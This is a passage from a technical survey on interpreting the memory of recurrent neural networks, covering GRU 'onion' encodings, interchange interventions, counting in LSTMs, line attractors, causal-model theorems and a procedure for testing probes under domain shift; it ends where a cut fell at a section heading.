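The larger networks store each position in its own directions. The two smallest do the task almost as well, but the linear swaps almost never work on them. Csordás and colleagues traced this difference to the gates. In a large network, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, so each part of the memory stores the symbol that arrived before its gate closed. In a small network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new symbol enters the memory at a smaller scale than the last.

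Decimal digits work in a similar way. The number 3.52 can store the sequence 3, 5, 2. To read it, we take the largest part, 3, and subtract it, which leaves 0.5 as the largest part of the remainder. The small GRUs do something close to this. The symbol with the largest scale determines the first output. That output returns as the next input, and the network can then remove the symbol and expose the next one. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation.

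No weighted sum can read the middle digit of such a number. Changing 3.52 to 4.52 leaves the middle digit the same, while the smaller change to 3.62 alters it. Swapping can't isolate the digit either, because the number has only one direction and copying it copies all three digits. But anyone who knows the scheme can easily edit the digit, for example by adding 0.2 to change the 5 to a 7.

The edit in the last column works on the same principle. It learns one vector per symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, it adds the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, multiplied by the scale for that position. In a control, holding fixed the parameters that let the scale decay with position lowered the edit's accuracy to 21 percent, so the edit depends on the learned scales.

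This result shows that a linear test can fail even when the memory contains the information. In the networks with 64 hidden values, a linear probe and a small non-linear probe both failed to recover the whole sequence at once, but a probe that produced the symbols one at a time and received its own earlier outputs succeeded. A researcher who tried only the first two might have concluded that the memory didn't contain the sequence, although the network could repeat it 97 percent of the time. Storage at different scales could also explain why the recursive values fitted poorly in the GRUs that did bracketed sums.

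A successful edit can also mislead, because it is stronger evidence of what the memory stores than of the format. The scale edit worked in 94 to 95 percent of cases even on the largest networks, which store each position in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate these networks' sharper gates well enough because the gates in every network close in order.

Onion storage works for repeating a list in order but would be useless to a network that needed the fifth item first. It appeared only in small networks on one artificial task. Csordás and colleagues expect it to appear in LSTMs too and think it could emerge in newer recurrent designs, such as state-space models like Mamba, but they tested neither.

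### Turning neurons up and swapping whole states

A researcher can also write a new value by scaling the existing one. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain recurrent networks to imitate a process that switches at random between hidden states, each with its own mix of output symbols. The networks' only input was random noise. The memory had a single resting point, rather than one for each hidden state, and settled there whenever the noise stopped. With noise, the memory circled between regions where it changed slowly, which corresponded to different outputs.

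In a network imitating a two-state process, Torre and colleagues identified two groups of three "kick neurons", one for each direction of switching. Setting a group's activity to zero trapped the memory in its current region, and doubling it made the memory overshoot the other region. Weakening or strengthening the noise signal that reaches the kick neurons from a larger population had the same two effects. Similar changes to other neurons left the switching intact. These opposite effects are better evidence that the kick neurons trigger switches than the silencing result alone, but they don't show where the network stores its current state. Researchers could test that by swapping only the memory's position on the circle and checking whether the mix of outputs changes to match.

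The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a larger model with about 27 million parameters, solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two memories, a fast low-level one and a slow high-level one. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained linear probes on both. For Sudoku, the probes were about 88 percent accurate at predicting whether a cell violated a row, column or box rule. For mazes, they were 92 to 96 percent accurate at predicting whether the proposed path was valid. The main results don't include the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, so these figures may be less impressive than they look. Removing the probe directions hurt performance no more than removing random ones.

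Replacing whole states had much larger effects. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted the high-level memory from another Sudoku puzzle, the model's answer shifted towards that puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the digits printed in the original. The same kind of replacement would automatically change the answer in the counting networks, but the Sudoku model receives the original puzzle again at every update, so the shift wasn't guaranteed.

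In the mazes, which memory mattered more depended on whether it was removed or replaced. Setting the low-level memory to zero throughout reduced the share of valid paths by 8.5 points, while setting the high-level one to zero reduced it by 32.5. Inserting a low-level memory from another maze, from the fourth step onwards, reduced valid paths by 43 to 56 points, but inserting a high-level one had little effect until the final step. Replacing the low-level memory probably did more damage than zeroing it because the model can rebuild an empty memory from the maze it is given, but follows a wrong one that looks normal.

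The maze figures don't confirm that explanation, because they measure only how many paths broke. A stricter test would check whether the new path follows the corridors of the other maze. Researchers could also learn more about the probes by copying only the probe's direction from one puzzle to another and checking whether the relevant part of the answer changes. Researchers have edited internal plans in networks that play the box-pushing game Sokoban to test this kind of specific prediction.

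### Edits that awaken an unused route

A swap can produce a memory that never occurs in normal operation, in which case the network's response may reveal little about how the network usually works. An extension of the bracket example shows how misleading the response can be.

Suppose the network with the holding cell and its idle copy also has a dormant cell, which stays at 0 on every normal string. The output layer adds the hidden values of the holding cell and the dormant cell, and prints a capital when the sum is above 0.4. Suppose also that alignment search has selected the diagonal between the idle copy and the dormant cell, the direction in which both rise together. A swap along this diagonal gives each cell half of the difference.

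| Run | Holding cell | Idle copy | Dormant cell | Sum of hidden values | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a bracket, unedited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lower case |
| Outside, after a swap from inside | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | capital |
| Inside a bracket, unedited | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | capital |
| Inside, after a swap from outside | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.30 | lower case |

The swaps work perfectly in both directions, although the network normally uses neither of the two cells. The unused copy supplies the information about the bracket, and the edit creates a new route from it to the output. The search doesn't rule out this diagonal, because training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output.

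*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions push memories outside their natural range. Some of this divergence is harmless because later computation doesn't use it. Changing only the idle copy, for example, has no effect. Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden route like the dormant cell. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), earlier researchers had already constructed a concrete example of such a case, and others disputed how often these cases arise in practice.

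One remedy is to penalize the search when it produces unnatural memories. *Addressing divergent representations* tests a training loss that does this along the swapped directions, and the loss reduces both harmful and harmless divergence. But the paper tested it only in simple settings and offers no general way to tell which divergence is harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds that in a real network nobody knows in advance which swaps succeed for the right reason, so such a method can't be checked against known answers.

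Designed tasks allow a better check, because researchers can often produce the memory that the swap should have created and compare it with the edited one. In the two-cell counting example, the swap gave (4, 6), the same memory as in a run that has actually seen five items. If an edited memory is close to genuine memories like this, its effect is unlikely to come from a dormant cell. In the bracket example, the comparison would reveal the problem, since no genuine run has 0.5 in the dormant cell. Researchers could also remove both suspect cells by fixing them at 0. This leaves every printed letter unchanged, which suggests that the network doesn't keep its bracket variable there.

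This objection matters less if the goal is only to steer a network's output, since a route that the edit itself created may be good enough for that. But such a route is no evidence that the network uses an activation as a given variable.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Csordás and colleagues give a good reason to look beyond linear maps, but the test becomes uninformative if the map is left unrestricted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map between memory and algorithm can be any reversible function.

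The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different internal states, and that the states can produce every possible output. Roughly, a powerful enough map can then identify the original input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable, and translate the swapped variable into a state that produces the required output. The network then only supplies distinguishable states, because the map implements the algorithm.

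The problem also appears in their experiments. They tested language models with random weights on a task that requires choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Untrained models can't do this, but with non-linear maps the swaps still reached 100 percent accuracy. On another task, comparing pairs for equality, accuracy exceeded 80 percent in random networks. But as the language models learned, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score.

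The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but linear maps miss variables such as the onion memories. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simpler map and a more accurate one. Linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either, since they fitted two different counting programs to the same GRUs. They didn't fully fit another program, scoring 72.2 percent on the GRUs with separate item and response symbols and 89.4 percent on those with a shared symbol.

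The dilemma seems less severe when researchers have an independent reason for the form of the map. For the onion memories, researchers based the form of the scale edit on the observed behavior of the gates, before anyone measured whether the edit would work. The edit is not linear in the usual sense, but it is also not very flexible. For a network with 64 hidden values, its 30 symbol vectors and four sets of scaling parameters contain 2,176 numbers, slightly more than the 2,016 free parameters in a rotation of the same memory.

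Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from the map by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained network, as they do with probes, or to a deliberately wrong algorithm.

Testing the map on values it was not fitted to would also help. Grant and colleagues withheld the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 when they trained their networks, but they drew their alignment data from all quantities. Researchers could fit the map on swaps between counts up to 10 and then test it on swaps between counts from 11 to 20. If the map captures the network's own scale for numbers, it should still work on the higher counts, apart from the gradual errors there, whereas a map that only links particular states to particular outputs would probably fail.

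## What theory and designed tasks say about which variables must be learned

For some tasks, we can work out what a network's memory must distinguish before looking inside the network. The past can affect later outputs only through the memory, so two histories that leave the memory in the same state lead to the same outputs whenever the same inputs follow. If the task requires different outputs after the two histories for some sequence of later inputs, a network that performs perfectly must be in different memory states after them.

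### The state argument on balanced brackets

Suppose a network reads a string of round brackets and must indicate at each step which symbols may come next if the string is to balance. An opening bracket is always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed whenever the depth, meaning the number of open brackets, is at least 1. Both symbols are therefore allowed after (( and after (((. Adding two closing brackets to each leaves the first string at depth 0, where only an opening bracket is allowed, and the second at depth 1, where both are allowed. A perfect network must therefore have been in different states after (( and (((, even though its outputs were the same.

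This works for any two depths, because closing all the brackets of the shallower history balances it but leaves brackets open in the deeper one. Strings of up to 50 characters reach depths from 0 to 25, so a network that makes no mistakes on them needs at least 26 states.

The argument also applies to rivers. If a snowy winter and a dry one would lead to different discharge under the same spring weather, a perfect predictor must be in different states at the end of the two winters.

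That strong conclusion requires few assumptions, but it applies only to the memory as a whole. A network could store depth 5 as a value of 5 in one cell, as the binary digits 101 across three cells, or as part of an onion code like the one in the small GRUs that repeated sequences. Some function of the state must recover the depth, but a linear probe may not be able to learn it. Even a cell that visibly tracks depth could be a copy that doesn't affect the output, while the cells that do affect it are elsewhere.

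The argument also gives only the minimum distinctions a network must make. The histories `(` and `()(` have the same depth and the same possible futures, but a network may still represent them differently. Conversely, a network needn't separate histories whose difference never matters later. If two mixtures of snow and groundwater always led to the same future discharge, a network could predict discharge perfectly without distinguishing them, even if the difference matters to a hydrologist.

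The training data limit the conclusion further. In strings of up to 50 characters, depth never exceeds 25, so a network that stops counting at 25 is perfect on all of them but fails on deeper ones, much as the leaky bracket cell fails on longer brackets. Real networks are also imperfect. Merging two states causes errors only when the difference between them matters, so a river model that scores 0.76 could have merged many states.

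### Counting with an LSTM and with a GRU

Artificial languages make it possible to check these points, because we know the variable that the network needs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain why an LSTM can count easily. With the forget and input gates both at 1 and the candidate at +1 or −1, the cell update becomes:

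```
c_t = c_{t-1} + 1    or    c_t = c_{t-1} − 1
```

The cell keeps its count when the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0. These settings are at the extremes of the gates' range, which training can reach and maintain fairly easily.

People often treat the GRU as a cheaper equivalent of the LSTM, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out, but its update is different:

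```
h_t = z * h_{t-1} + (1 − z) * candidate
```

The two weights add up to 1 and the candidate lies between −1 and 1, so the hidden value can't leave that range. A GRU could count by halving the value at every symbol, but it would then have to distinguish 0.00098 after ten symbols from 0.00049 after eleven. It also couldn't count back down using the same hidden value, because that would require doubling it and z never exceeds 1.

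Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. They prove the same for plain recurrent networks with ReLU activations, whereas Weiss and colleagues conclude that those networks can count without limit. The disagreement is probably about what finite precision allows. Strictly, any memory with a fixed number of bits has finitely many states. An LSTM counter in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stops at 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes the stored number, but that limit is far greater than the length of any string in these experiments.

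Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden values to accept correct strings and reject incorrect ones in two languages. Strings in the first language have n a's followed by n b's, and strings in the second add n c's at the end. Each test set contained 1,000 strings, with n up to 200 for the first language and 150 for the second, and each letter's count differed from n by at most two.

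| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM reliable up to | LSTM test accuracy | GRU test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, n b's | 100 | n = 256 | 100 | 87.0 |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 50 | n = 100 | 98.6 | 86.9 |

The GRU made mistakes even within its training range. It accepted strings with one b too many once n passed 38, and it accepted nine a's followed by ten b's and twelve c's. Plots of the LSTMs show one cell that counts in the two-letter language and two such cells in the three-letter language. No similar counting is clear in the GRUs.

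### Where the count drifts

Beyond n = 256, the LSTM began to reject correct strings and accept strings with one extra b. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that don't quite reach their extremes, so that a cell might go up by 0.99 for each a and down by only 0.98 for each b.

A rough calculation shows why training leaves such an error in place. Suppose the network accepts a string if the counter ends within half a step of zero. To fail just after n = 256, the counter must drift by about 0.5/256, or 0.002, for every pair of letters. At n = 100, the longest case in training, the error is 0.2 and causes no mistakes. At n = 1,000, the error is 2 and the network gives the wrong answer. But the cell's correlation with the true count over that string is still above 0.999, so a test of tracking based on correlation would miss the error, even though the task requires an exact count.

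Such failures are common. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) reports that linear recurrent networks also fail to count brackets in long strings. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) reports no known case of a network trained by gradient descent performing well on strings orders of magnitude longer than its training strings. It presents a hand-built LSTM that counts correctly, and shows that this network isn't an optimum of the standard training objectives.

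In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), a correct hand-built network for the two-letter language had a training loss of 1,532.3, while a network trained by gradient descent reached 1,529.5. The trained network therefore fits the training sample slightly better than the correct one, but its weights take about 5,500 bits to describe, compared with 274 for the correct network. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks to be both accurate and short to describe. The resulting networks were small enough for them to prove that several are correct on every possible input, which testing could not establish.

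### One counter per kind of bracket

The two-letter language needs a counter that changes direction only once, from counting up to counting down. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) used brackets, where the count can change direction at any time. The networks had to predict the set of possible next symbols at every step, and a string was scored as correct only if every prediction was right. The training strings had 2 to 50 characters and the long test strings had 52 to 100. In two languages with several kinds of bracket, each kind only had to balance separately, so ([)] was valid. In another, the brackets also had to nest properly.

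The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs on the long strings. The number of states is the minimum given by the state argument for strings of up to 50 characters.

| Brackets | What the network must keep | States needed | LSTM | GRU | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | one depth | 26 | 100 | 84.4 | 7.2 |
| Two kinds, separate | two depths | 351 | 99.4 | 93.1 | 2.8 |
| Six kinds, separate | six depths | 736,281 | 98.1 | 85.1 | 0.2 |
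| Two kinds, nested | ordered list of open brackets | 67,108,863 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The LSTMs handled three quarters of a million combinations with only eight cells. In a plot of one of these networks, six of the eight cells closely follow the six depths. According to the state argument, the network must distinguish the combinations, but it doesn't need a separate cell for each depth, so the evidence for separate cells comes from the plot. Suzgun and colleagues didn't remove or overwrite any cells. An easy test would be to add 1 to the cell for square brackets and check whether the network then allows exactly one more closing square bracket and otherwise behaves as before.

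An LSTM with a single cell also learned the task for one kind of bracket. In that case, theory can partly replace the missing intervention, because a network that gets every string right must store the depth, and this one has only one unit to store it in.

Suzgun and colleagues also found units that counted how long the string was, which the task doesn't require.

Every network failed on nested brackets, even on the training strings, where the best LSTM got 52 percent right. After ([ the next closing bracket must be square, and after [( it must be round, so the network has to remember the order. Yet an LSTM with four cells was perfect at a task that looks similar, supplying the missing last bracket of a nested string. That task requires only two memory states, because a balanced string contains an even number of round brackets. The missing bracket is therefore round if the network has seen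 an odd number of them and square otherwise. A perfect score is evidence only that the network has learned the distinctions its particular task requires, and these may not be obvious.

### States that stay where they are

Counting languages have a known variable, but we can't learn from the state argument how a network trained on ordinary text carries its information forward. One way to find out is to treat the memory as a moving point and look for fixed points, which are states h* that the network's update leaves unchanged, or nearly so, when the input is zero. Researchers find them numerically by starting from many states that the network visits and adjusting each one to reduce the size of the next step.

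Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the update. With Δh for the distance from the fixed point and J and K for tables of sensitivities to the memory and the input, it is:

```
Δh_t = J Δh_{t-1} + K x_t
```

In certain directions, one step multiplies the distance by a number λ. If λ is 0.5, the distance shrinks to almost nothing after a few steps. If λ is 0.99, it takes about 100 steps to fall to 37 percent of its starting value, and if λ is 0.999, about 1,000. In general, this takes 1/|ln|λ|| steps.

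A line attractor is a row of fixed points. A memory state pushed off the line quickly returns to it, but a state on the line stays where it is, so its position along the line can store a quantity. An LSTM cell that holds its count is a simple example.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found approximate line attractors in networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the hidden state. About 500 fixed points lay along a curve in this space. Words such as "great" moved the hidden state one way along the curve and words such as "horrible" moved it the other way, while neutral words had little effect. Information decayed with a time constant of about 1,000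 words along the slowest direction and about 100 words along the next two. An average review has about 175 words, so the slowest direction retains roughly 84 percent of an early word's effect until the end.

The curve was also aligned with the output weights, so the network's position along it directly affects the verdict. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the memory and the review's sentiment. However, the linear rule has an error of about 10 percent at each step, and the errors accumulate. A classifier that used only the linear rules did much worse than the LSTM, so the rules don't fully explain what the network does.

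Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks essentially count positive and negative words. The stored variable would then be a running tally, a proxy for the reviewer's opinion. A tally works well on these data. A classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4 percent accuracy on the Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1 percent for the LSTM, and it beat every recurrent network on a set of film reviews.

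The remaining difference on Yelp might come from phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this in an artificial task where "not" and "extremely" change the effect of later words. It again found an approximate line attractor, along with quickly decaying directions that hold the modifying word's effect for a few steps. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape when there are more than two classes. With three classes, for example, the shape is a triangle.

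### What recurs across separately trained networks

The 20 Italian networks, most of which stored grammatical number in the same way, all shared one design. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues also varied the design, training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. For each task, they combined four designs (LSTMs, GRUs and two others) with three sizes, two activation functions, four strengths of regularization and 30 random starts.

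One task was to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. There are eight combinations, so by the state argument a network needs at least eight states. A representative network had exactly eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the memory from one corner to another when an input changed. Graphs of the fixed points and the routes between them were very similar across network designs.

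The geometry was much less consistent. How the memory stretched and bent the cube depended on the design and the activation function. In another task, networks had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. A common measure sometimes gave a higher similarity score to a trained and an untrained network than to two trained ones. All designs used approximate line attractors for this task, but the plain networks stored the sum in one slow direction, while the LSTMs and GRUs spread it over several.

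Some of the agreement on fixed points comes from the method. The comparison required every network to have the same number of fixed points, so for the three-channel task Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the less than 10 percent of networks with an unusual number. The networks they compared had also learned from the same kind of data, so any proxy in those data would recur across networks. Recurrence therefore isn't evidence that a result would hold after a domain shift.

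These results fit the state argument well. The task determines which states a network must distinguish and how it moves between them, but largely not how it encodes them. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) point out that when a network holds variables as weighted sums of its units' activity, any invertible linear mixture of those variables describes the same computation equally well. They also simulate networks in which nearly all units change what they respond to while the computed variables stay the same. An interpretation of cell 4 in one network therefore can't be expected to apply to cell 4 in another, even if both have learned the same thing.

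### What success under many shifts implies

The state argument concerns distinctions that affect the output, so it can't tell a world cause from a proxy that fits the training data equally well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, get further by assuming success under many domain shifts. Their theorem applies to any agent that makes decisions, including a network that makes predictions, and it has these premises:

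- The environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect, and it includes every common cause of those variables. The agent may observe only some of them.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. Forecasting meets this condition, but most games and navigation tasks don't. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to those.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise there would be nothing to adapt to.
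- The shifts include every local intervention on every environment variable, and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by setting it to a constant or adding 2 to it.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred and gets no further training. Under every shift, its expected score is at most a small amount δ, the regret, below the best possible score.

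If these conditions hold, someone who knows how the agent responds to each shift can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score. Its errors shrink to zero as δ does, although the model may omit weak causal links when δ is above zero. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities, for example ones that make a variable change how widely outcomes vary but never the expected score.

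A small example shows how the reconstruction works. A forecaster predicts "flood" or "no flood", scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and sees no other data. Heavy snow would cause a flood with probability 0.8, which we want to recover from the forecasts alone. We tell the forecaster that with probability p someone will make the snow heavy, and that otherwise someone will prevent any flood. The probability of a flood is then 0.8p. As p increases, a perfect forecaster switches to "flood" when this probability passes 0.5, at p = 0.625. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 recovers 0.8. We can then repeat the procedure with the snow removed. If the result differs, snow has a causal effect on floods.

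A forecaster with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch anywhere between p = 0.5625 and p = 0.6875. We could then conclude only that the probability lies between 0.73 and 0.89.

Success under one shift supports a much weaker conclusion. If the forecaster correctly predicts "flood" in one new basin with heavy snow, we learn only that it treats a flood there as more likely than not. It might put the probability at 0.51 or 0.99, or it might rely on cold weather and ignore snow. Similarly, the leaky bracket cell passes a test on brackets with three characters inside, even though this is a shift from training on five. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles a smaller set of shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't specify which knowledge.

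An agent can't always learn which variables cause which from its training data. Suppose a network learns from records of fever and infection, and that snow and floods have the same joint probabilities as fever and infection. A drug that only lowers a patient's fever leaves the infection as likely as before, but removing the snow makes a flood less likely. The network may not be able to tell from the records alone which variable influences the other, so it needs more information or additional assumptions to adapt correctly in both cases.

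Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that the model can be calculated from the policy. Even when every premise holds, the theorem doesn't imply that any particular part of the memory encodes the model.

### Relations that stay the same across environments

Nobody can apply every intervention to a river, but data from different places and periods often already contain some useful shifts. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such differences to look for causes. If a set of predictors contains all the direct causes of a target, the relation between those predictors and the target should stay the same when something else in the environment changes. In the linear case they assume that, for every environment e:

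```
Y_e = μ + X_e γ + ε_e
```

The constant μ, the weights γ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same everywhere, while the predictors X may vary in any way. The noise must also be independent of the predictors with nonzero weights. Proxies usually don't meet these conditions.

Suppose spring discharge equals the snow in a basin plus noise, and snow depends on how cold the winter was. Each unit of cold adds one unit of snow in region A but only 0.4 in region B, which is drier. In both regions, cold has a variance of 1, while the part of snow that cold doesn't explain and the noise in discharge each have a variance of 0.5. Fitting discharge separately in each region gives these results.

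| Predictors | Weights in A | Weights in B | Unexplained variance in A | Unexplained variance in B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.00 | 1.16 | no |
| Cold | 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |
| Snow | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| Snow and cold | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |

The method tests every possible set of predictors this way and keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes, which here leaves snow. If the statistical test wrongly rejects the set of true causes at most 5 percent of the time, the method selects a false cause at most 5 percent of the time. The researcher doesn't need to know what changed between the environments.

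With only one environment, even the empty set of predictors passes, so the method identifies no causes. Adding environments can change this, but does not always. If region B were as wet as A and differed only in having more variable winters, the relation between cold and discharge would be the same in both. Cold alone would pass, as would snow alone, and because those sets share no predictor, the method would again identify no causes. A new domain helps separate a world cause from a proxy only if the link between them changes there.

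The assumptions can fail in practice. Peters and colleagues assume there are no interventions on the target itself, so a new dam that changes how a river releases its water could make even the true causes fail the test. Hidden variables that influence both a predictor and the target can have the same effect. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) adds that the output of any causal discovery method is hard to check using only the data at hand.

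The method could be applied directly to memory cells, by looking for cells whose relation to discharge is the same in every region, but it would not show which cells the network uses. A copy of a good snow cell would pass this test as easily as the original, even if the copy had no effect on the network's output. A lesser problem is that an exhaustive search over 64 cells would involve about 18 billion billion sets, so researchers would have to choose a few candidates first.

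## How to test whether a reading holds in a new domain

A reading that fits the training data can fail elsewhere in several ways, and each calls for a different response. Suppose an LSTM forecasts an office building's electricity use an hour ahead from the time of day, the outdoor temperature and a door sensor that counts people passing through but doesn't register whether they are entering or leaving. It is trained on data from one office, where people arrive in the morning and leave in the evening. A linear probe on the cell state recovers the number of people in the building, and pushing the memory along the probe's direction raises the forecast, so the network seems to store this number and use it. Researchers then apply the network to four other offices.

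- Tracking is lost in office A, where a second shift replaces the first at two in the afternoon. The network has learned to add people who pass the door before noon and subtract those who pass later, so the count in its memory falls to zero at the change of shift although the building stays full.
- Tracking survives in office B, but with a changed offset. The climate there is warm, which shifts the cell values, so the probe reports 30 people too many at every hour. A changed scale, such as a probe that reports half the true number, is a failure of the same kind.
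- Tracking survives in office C, but the network no longer uses the count. The winters are very cold there, and low temperatures close the output gates of the cells involved. The cells still hold the count, but it doesn't reach the forecast.
- The network still tracks and uses the count in office D, but the count is no longer relevant to the task. Lights and machines run there day and night, so electricity use doesn't depend on how many people are in the building.

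### The procedure

Seven steps are enough to tell these outcomes apart.

1. Write down the reading and its rivals before looking at the new data. Name the unit or direction, the variable, the effect that changing it should have, and the result that would count as a failure.
2. Choose new data on which the rivals predict different values.
3. Run the network on these data with its weights unchanged, and apply the old probe with its own weights and threshold unchanged.
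4. Compare this frozen probe with a recalibrated one and a refitted one.
5. Repeat the intervention in the new domain, and compare its effect on the output with the effect that the variable really has there.
6. Repeat the tests on control units or random directions, and compare the probe with a baseline that receives only the network's inputs.
7. Repeat everything on networks trained from other random starting weights.

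Unlike the theorem of Richens and Everitt, the procedure doesn't require every possible shift, so its conclusions apply only to the domains the researchers tested.

### Frozen, recalibrated and refitted probes

The three probes in step 4 differ in how much they learn from the new domain. With c for the cell state and ŝ for the estimate of the variable, they are:

```
frozen:         ŝ = b + β · c         b and β from the old domain
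recalibrated:   ŝ = a + k (β · c)     β from the old domain, a and k from the new one
refitted:       ŝ = b' + β' · c       b' and β' from the new domain
```

Recalibration can correct an offset or a scale, but it can't change which of two moments gets the higher estimate, as long as the scale factor k is positive. If the best k is negative, the direction tracks the variable in reverse in the new domain, and the reading has failed. For a yes-or-no variable, recalibrating usually means moving the threshold. Researchers should score the recalibrated reading on data they didn't use for fitting.

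If the frozen probe fails and the recalibrated one works, the direction still tracks the variable. If only the refitted probe works, the memory contains information about the variable, but not in the original direction.

The table gives results for the offices. All the numbers are invented. The number of people has a standard deviation of 30 in every office, so a probe that always output the average would have an error of 30.

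| | First office | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the frozen probe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of a clock-only baseline | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error of the frozen probe (people) | 9 | 37 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| Error of the recalibrated probe (people) | 9 | 26 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Error of the refitted probe (people) | 9 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
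| Forecast change after copying in 40 more people (kW) | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Real effect of 40 more people (kW) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Forecast error, ignoring constant bias (kW) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The clock-only baseline predicts the first office's average number of people at each hour. It does almost as well as the probe in that office, so the probe's success there is little evidence that it tracks the number of people rather than the time of day. Attendance in offices B, C and D varies a lot from day to day, and the probe clearly outperforms the baseline there. But everyone in those offices still arrives in the morning, so only office A reveals the rule of adding before noon and subtracting after.

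Forecast error alone would be a poor test of whether the reading holds. The error is 7 kW in offices A, C and D, although the network no longer encodes the count in A, doesn't use it in C, and uses it in D, where it doesn't matter. In office B, the forecast is as accurate as before, but the frozen probe's count would be off by about 30 people. A network can also forecast well from other cells, so good forecasts wouldn't confirm the reading.

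A refitted probe alone is even less informative, because its error is between 10 and 13 people in all four offices. It succeeds in office A because other cells record recent door traffic, and new weights can estimate the number of people from that.

### Data that separate the rivals

The most useful evidence on choosing test data comes from transformers rather than recurrent networks. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) studies models that answer questions about video. Its probe predicts whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed for the answer. The paper scores the probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

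The obvious alternative explanation is elapsed time, since evidence is more likely to have appeared the longer a video has played. When all the negative examples came from before the evidence, a predictor using only elapsed time scored 0.950. When they came from both before and after it, that predictor scored 0.527, while the probes still scored between 0.733 and 0.905 in seven models. Ben-Ami and colleagues also kept the frames the same and changed only the question, so that sufficient evidence became insufficient, or the reverse. The probe's ranking changed accordingly for 66.1 percent of pairs, which an explanation based only on the frames can't account for.

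Data that look new may also overlap with the training data. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which a request is safe or unsafe depending on a photograph. When they split one of these datasets by the wording of the requests, 58.5 percent of its records shared a photograph across the split. They could then recover every held-out label just by looking up the length of the image file.

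They also built a set in which neither the image nor the request alone is enough to tell whether a case is unsafe. Each group has four cases, which pair a safe and a hazardous scene with requests to describe the scene or act on it. Only acting on the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that uses only the image or only the text can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Probes on two models ranked it first in 95.8 and 93.0 percent. Probes given image and text states from separate runs still reached 93.0 and 85.9 percent, so most of the signal doesn't require the model to combine the two. Without that baseline, the scores would look like much stronger evidence that the models do.

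### When recalibration is enough

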